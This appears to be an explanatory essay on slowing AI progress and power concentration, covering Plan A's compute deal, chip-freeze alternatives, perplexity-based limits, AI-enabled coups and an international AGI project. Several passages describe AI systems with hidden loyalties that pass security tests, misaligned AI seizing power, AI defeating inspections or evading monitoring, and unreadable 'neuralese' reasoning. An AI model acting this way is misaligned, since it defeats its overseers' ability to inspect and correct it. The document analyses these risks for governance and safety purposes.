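A secret project is the obvious way to cheat on a deal to slow or pause AI progress. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres, which countries can declare and inspect, so a hidden project would have very little. He adds that anyone who thinks a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the big companies to get there in months. If such a cluster could do this, the case for a deal would be stronger, but the deal would also be harder to keep because a small hidden project could defeat it.

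The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Even if it did, Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### The dry tinder objection

Plan A holds back software while the world keeps building chips. This creates a compute overhang, a stock of chips that would speed up progress once the restraint ended. Davidson compares the approach to stopping a fire outside a city while filling the city with dry tinder.

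Davidson reads the AI Futures Project's figures as implying that compute will grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The group estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. In a hypothetical case, the chips of 2030 could run 100,000 AI researchers, and an explosion starting then would last a year.

| Year the deal breaks | Compute, relative to 2030 | AI researchers the chips could run | Length of the explosion |
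|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1x | 100,000 | a year |
| 2033 | 100x | 10 million | about two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000x | 1 billion | about 14 hours |

The last row extrapolates the fivefold rule across four orders of magnitude, and some research steps have to happen in sequence no matter how many chips are available. But Davidson's argument doesn't depend on an explosion as short as 14 hours, because governments would struggle to respond even to one that lasted two months.

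Software would add to the overhang. Under Plan A, companies can research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned algorithms almost at once. As the 2030s went on, more companies and countries would have enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion, and each might move first for fear that another would.

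The damage depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson grants that if an explosion were already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it faster could hardly make things worse. But if scarce compute would otherwise have prevented a software explosion, the extra chips could cause one, so the compute objection makes Plan A look more dangerous even though it is reassuring about the default path.

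### The threat to destroy the chips

Plan A addresses this problem with "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada, where the other side could seize or destroy them with less risk of a world war. New chips would also need regular coded messages from the rival country to keep working. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy what the other had built since the deal began.

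Davidson doubts that countries could enforce a slowdown by destroying a cheat's chips. Even a few days' delay in detecting the cheating or destroying the chips could be too long, because the intelligence explosion might already be over. The cheat might also be using millions of AI systems to defeat the inspections. And the other country would have to be willing to act, when fear of retaliation gives it a reason to do nothing. This differs from nuclear deterrence, which works because fear of retaliation discourages a country from attacking in the first place.

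China would have a further reason to hold back. By 2040 in the scenario, it has 20% of the world's compute and the United States has 35%. Both also keep chips in storage beyond the other's reach, in proportion to what they owned before the deal, so the American stockpile is ten times larger. Destroying all the other chips would therefore leave China much further behind. To prevent quick rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

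Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge and says it should be, so that nobody destroys data centres over a trade dispute. If a country broke the deal and the others let it proceed, he argues, they would have judged the danger to be fairly low, and the world would still have gained several years to prepare. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a government would weigh the danger against the loss of its own data centres, and Kokotajlo accepts that this loss grows as the economy comes to depend on AI. Each year, governments would therefore need to see a greater danger before they would destroy data centres, while the potential explosion also became faster.

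Davidson suggests, as one remedy, having very reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could wreck both economies.

### Freezing chips instead of software

Davidson would instead start by banning new chips and chip factories and letting capabilities grow slowly through better software. If the deal then broke down, countries would have to spend years building factories before they had the compute that Plan A would have given them.

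He concedes that growth through compute is probably safer while the deal holds. Developers with plenty of chips can run large models that reason in readable text, while those short of chips have more reason to use "neuralese", internal reasoning that people can't read but that may be more efficient. Software ideas also leak to secret projects more easily than chips do.

Kokotajlo calls the alternative very reasonable and says he would be happy with it, but he prefers Plan A for two main reasons. The first is that people can destroy a data centre but can't uninvent an algorithm. The second is that a safe method might need ten times as much compute as an unsafe one, and that much compute would be available only if the supply of chips is growing.

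Davidson argues for starting with software because it keeps options open. Governments could add chips later, whereas starting with chips would mean having to destroy valuable property to change course. I find no decisive answer in the exchange, though the political point favours Davidson, because governments would find it very hard to give up data centres even though they are physically easy to destroy.

 

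However, a ban on chips would not stop AI from improving. Eth and Davidson warned in 2025 that even if the software loop fizzled out, AI could keep improving on a fixed stock of hardware at about its present overall rate for a year or so after full automation. Davidson's alternative therefore needs limits on software research as well, and inspectors would have to judge how fast the permitted research was progressing.

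### Between a full halt and no slowdown

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligence, proposes a treaty for a full halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that leads toward superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI.

MIRI's Nate Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written. In remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares expects people who work on alignment with AI to settle on wrong answers and push ahead. But Soares also thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop.

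Kokotajlo's main objection to a halt is that it wouldn't last, and that progress would then resume at full speed. A secret project could also overtake everyone who had stopped. He says he might change his mind if he were convinced that countries could keep such a deal for decades. His team has run about ten role-playing exercises that began with a US-China agreement. In roughly two of them, the players restricted compute without making research transparent, and learned little about alignment. A new administration then lifted the restrictions and lost control of AI. These exercises illustrate the worry, but they are weak evidence about what governments would do.

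Others see no reason to slow down. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds Plan A implausible because he doesn't believe superintelligence implies near-omnipotence. Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon, agrees that anyone who doesn't think so should oppose the plan. Their disagreement matters less for MacAskill's proposal, because if no explosion followed, his convention would have delayed progress by a month, while Plan A would have imposed a decade of controls.

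Kokotajlo now also favours a less demanding first step. He wishes the scenario had begun with American regulation, and tentatively suggests requiring AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He guesses this would slow progress by 25–50%. He argues it would also slow China, because so much Chinese work copies American advances.

Eth distinguishes between pausing and pacing AI progress. In the comparison Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a pause means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off. Eth and Davidson's fivefold threshold is a form of pacing, while MacAskill proposes a month-long pause. Plan A combines the two by allowing years of growth but stopping for a time at expert-level AI.

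Eth was interpreting the Pacing the Frontier letter, which 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies had signed when it appeared on 28 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask for a pause now (Fortune, 2026). They accept that slowing down alone is not viable for any company. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disagrees. He argues that the danger is now great enough for one company to stop by itself, and that this would make it easier for others to follow.

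### What a limit would measure

All of these plans except a complete halt need a way to tell when AI has reached a limit. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity for this in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and developers calculate it from the model's loss, which is its average prediction error during the first stage of training.

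Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. Perplexity is attractive partly because it doesn't depend on how far a company has automated its research.

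Loss per token, the simplest version of the measure, isn't comparable between companies. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. The second model's loss per token will be 23% lower, so it will seem closer to the limit. Measuring the loss per character of an agreed text would fix this.

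A deeper problem is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), raised this in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. His example, as reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), is that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

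Kaplan also argues that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on the first stage of training could also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Pachocki had allowed for measurements other than loss, so the two mainly disagree about how much to rely on loss.

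Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The last measure is close to what Eth and Davidson proposed in 2025 and is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion. But it is hard for outsiders to check, because the companies hold the data, and a company close to the limit would have the strongest reason to report a low figure.

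## How full automation could concentrate power, and what slowing does to that risk

Rulers have always needed the cooperation of people who could refuse it. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can stall an unlawful order, and workers can strike. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even dictators need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that those supporters can abandon them. If AI and robots did all of these people's work, whoever controlled them could govern without anyone else's cooperation.

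In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by relying on AI instead of the people whose help it would otherwise need. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the danger in *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 Forethought report. They think a single person might be able to carry out such a coup, even in an established democracy.

### Three routes to a coup

A president or general could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only that person, then order them to do what people would have refused to do. The leaders of an AI project could build AI that was secretly loyal to them, and it might pass security tests, be deployed in the military and act on that loyalty only later. More gradually, a few executives or officials with exclusive access to the strongest systems could use their superhuman help with strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking to build up power until a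 coup was possible.

Full automation of AI research would make hidden loyalties and exclusive access easier to arrange. Building a frontier model now takes many skilled staff, any of whom could notice something wrong, resign or talk to a journalist. With full automation, a handful of people could direct the whole project.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to write rules against using AI to seize power, and to enforce them on their own executives too. Auditors would check models for hidden loyalties, and companies would share their strongest systems with several independent groups. Governments would set principles for their own use of AI, supervise developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one disloyal model couldn't compromise all of them. They also advise against merging AI development into a single project unless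 other risks make that necessary.

Some of these safeguards depend on governments accepting AI that can refuse their orders. In a 2026 essay for Forethought, Davidson recalls that the US government threatened to destroy Anthropic when the company insisted that its systems not carry out legal mass surveillance. A government could threaten a company in the same way for training its models to refuse unlawful orders.

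### Whether a coup could work

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar judge a private company less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world, because its government can monitor it and take it over by force. This is in some tension with MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggestion that a leading company could very rapidly build an automated army from scratch, though that would work only if the government failed to notice in time. Hidden loyalties look like a more plausible route for a company, since the government itself would buy and deploy the weapons that secretly obeyed the company. If the government did seize the company, the risk would shift to the head of state, who would control both the army and the best AI.

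Armed forces might also refuse to hand their weapons to AI that obeys one person, and replacing a whole military would take years. But a rival's automated army would pressure them to automate quickly, and a plotter may not need the whole military. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stood aside.

The AI might also not obey the plotter. An AI that took over a country and then handed power to the person who had ordered it to would seem to be aligned, so anyone who expects AI to be misaligned might worry less about human coups. One reply in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* is that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check, so an attempted coup would make it much easier for misaligned AI to seize power for itself. This seems right, and it means that some safeguards help against both human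 coups and AI takeover, since an audit for hidden loyalties is a search for hidden goals of any kind.

### How small leads widen

Exclusive access matters most if nobody else has AI of similar strength. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that when growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes proportionally larger over time, even if everyone follows the same growth path.

The earlier software example shows how much this could matter. Suppose two companies with equal chips follow the same path a month apart, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. The leader's software is twice as efficient as the follower's when the follower starts. How that gap then changes depends on r, the returns to software research.

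| r | Leader's advantage when the follower starts | After the leader's tenth doubling | After its twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2x | 6x | 86x |
| 1.0 | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| 0.8 | 2x | 1.15x | 1.02x |

A month's lead can become decisive if the loop speeds up, but it almost vanishes if the loop slows down. The table assumes r stays constant and the follower can't copy or steal anything, so it probably overstates how far ahead a real leader would get.

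A leader could also make a temporary advantage permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples include buying up rare minerals and the best sites for power stations before others see their value, building solar farms on the high seas or in space, filing patents on an unprecedented scale and shaping regulation. If AI replaced most labour, income would flow mainly to the owners of capital and land, and other people would find it much harder to gain influence by working.

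### Who controls each kind of explosion

A software explosion would favour whoever already has the most chips and the best algorithms. Davidson and colleagues expect that to be the United States, and possibly a single company there. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

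If progress also required better chips, the leader would depend on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, any of which could withhold something essential. An intelligence explosion that required new factories, mines and power stations would involve still more countries, including China and the Gulf states.

But wider distribution doesn't necessarily favour democracy. Davidson and colleagues think authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster, because they have looser regulation and can sustain higher savings rates. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that this could shift power decisively away from democracies. A weak software loop would therefore make it less likely that one company dominates everyone, but would give some dictatorships a better chance of catching up.

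### Whether slowing spreads power or gathers it

Holding AI progress to a steady pace would stop leads from widening in the way the table shows. Kokotajlo argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that Plan A would also narrow leads, because published research would let other companies catch up. By the mid-2030s in the scenario, companies in several countries have reached the permitted ceiling and AI has become a commodity. Published training records would also make it harder for executives or officials to abuse their control of AI, because outsiders could see what goals and values they were putting into it.

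In the scenario, the United States and China's combined share of the world's compute falls from about 90% today to 55% in 2040, so everybody else's share rises from about 10% to 45%. Davidson's alternative, a ban on new chips, would tend to preserve the shares that existed when it began. The ban might be safer if the deal broke down, but it would leave the United States with most of the world's compute.

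Even under Plan A, most people would lose the ability to check their rulers by threatening to strike. Around 2036 in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and people receive a dividend that governments fund by limiting and charging for compute and robots. Most people would then have no work to withhold and would depend on the state for much of their income. Slowing gives a society time to build other checks on rulers before that happens.

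Critics of Plan A fear that enforcing it would itself concentrate power. Kokotajlo says customers would keep their privacy, but one critic reads the plan as fully guaranteeing it for only about a millionth of the compute. On that reading, the guarantee would be full for the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, partial for another 100 million, and absent for another 100 billion. The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines. If the whole economy ran on AI, governments would have the technical means to read almost everything.

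The critic argues more forcefully that governments could keep the inspections and drop the privacy rules. Each side's threat to destroy the other's data centres helps protect the limits on AI, because both fear losing a race. That threat wouldn't protect the privacy rules, because neither government would wreck its own economy for the privacy of the other's citizens.

The deal also lacks a set procedure for settling disputes. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a 2026 post sympathetic to the plan, quotes the plan's answer for when a country dislikes another's research: "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it." A bad settlement could also last. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI could one day enforce agreements indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret them. Another critic worries that a binding deal with China could guarantee a dictator permanent control over part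 of space and everyone who later lives there.

Plan A replies that surveillance would be worse without a deal, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about it. It says the plan would still work with far more private use and without the ban on open-weight models. It accepts that advanced AI concentrates power by default, but argues that a consortium of governments, some of them democratic, would be much better than a single global dictator.

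This is a good answer to the claim that Plan A is worse than doing nothing, but it doesn't show how to stop governments from removing the protections. The deal would probably shift power from the leading companies and the leading country to the governments that enforce the limits. That makes a single winner less likely, but it also makes states stronger at home.

Stricter secrecy would make the problem worse. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader proposed making it a serious crime to share advanced AI knowledge with researchers without a security clearance, and placing American and Chinese officials in each other's labs. Another replied that if those labs discovered a very efficient method, both governments could secretly use it to run superintelligent AI.

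### An international project

MacAskill has explored a different arrangement, in which several governments would build AGI together. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents most of this work, like his plan for a convention, as unfinished notes.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill models the project on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members. He suggests nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia,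 New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. To pass a major decision, the United States would therefore need the support of at least five of the other eight.

Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Half of its data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt the model unless six founders agreed.

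MacAskill wants this monopoly so that the project can slow down during an intelligence explosion, even if only for a few months at a time. To get far enough ahead, the project would first pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but he would gladly give up that time for more control.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn against such a monopoly. MacAskill argues that a coalition is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because its members fear one another and will demand checks. The kill switches would have to keep working against a country with half the data centres and, eventually, superintelligent help. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) is useful evidence that governments can share a valuable technology, but no member could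 have used communications satellites to overpower the others.

MacAskill tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option, though he expects many details of his proposal to be wrong. The concentration of power is among his main hesitations when he compares such a project with well-regulated private development. A 2026 interview summary, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, describes the project mainly as a safer alternative to one run by the United States alone.

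The case for involving several governments is strongest if the first AGI project could become a de facto world government. MacAskill and Hadshar think this could happen if a large intelligence explosion gave one project an overwhelming lead. They tentatively recommend a coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes, because under one person, one vote, a country could seize power by rapidly creating new citizens, perhaps digital ones. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible promises that the project would respect their sovereignty. The arrangement would be temporary. MacAskill's draft treaty calls for a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

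They prefer democracies to a worldwide vote partly because they think it more feasible. They also argue that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going on to include all eight billion multiplies it by only another 80. This is a reasonable argument about the diversity of values represented, but it gives the excluded billions little reason to accept the result.

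### What middle powers could do

Middle powers are countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, which have some influence over AI but trail the United States and China. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson offers them what he calls the best plan he could think of.

The United States needs other countries' chips, equipment and diplomatic support to compete with China. Davidson thinks these countries should use that leverage while they still have it to demand access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. They could also host data centres, invest in AI companies, and build factories and robots. If the United States refused access, he thinks they should be willing to sell chips and equipment to China instead, which he admits is far outside mainstream politics. Later, they could demand kill switches on American data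 centres.

As a backup, Davidson suggests other countries insist on superintelligence that refuses to help one country crush another. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked, so it might give up little that it wanted. But for the promise to be binding, the United States would have to be unable to retrain or replace the AI, even by changing its laws or using its army. Davidson concedes that such an irrevocable transfer of power to AI might seem insane to Americans and would be very hard to verify.

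Davidson advises middle powers against developing frontier AI themselves, because catching up looks very hard. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* disagrees, arguing that a partnership of such countries could build frontier models and needs to do so to protect its members' sovereignty. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is closer to Davidson's view, concluding that these countries can't match the United States or China across the whole industry and shouldn't try to be self-sufficient.

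In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy writer Anton Leicht sees no way the US government would let any other country dictate what it does on AI. That doubt applies most to the kill switches in Davidson's and MacAskill's plans, and less to ordinary access deals, because AI companies want foreign customers anyway. Davidson warns that middle powers will lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead, so a slower intelligence explosion would give them longer to bargain. He also argues for keeping them strong partly because they could press for a slowdown, though he acknowledges that more competing powers could mean more wars and more reckless races.
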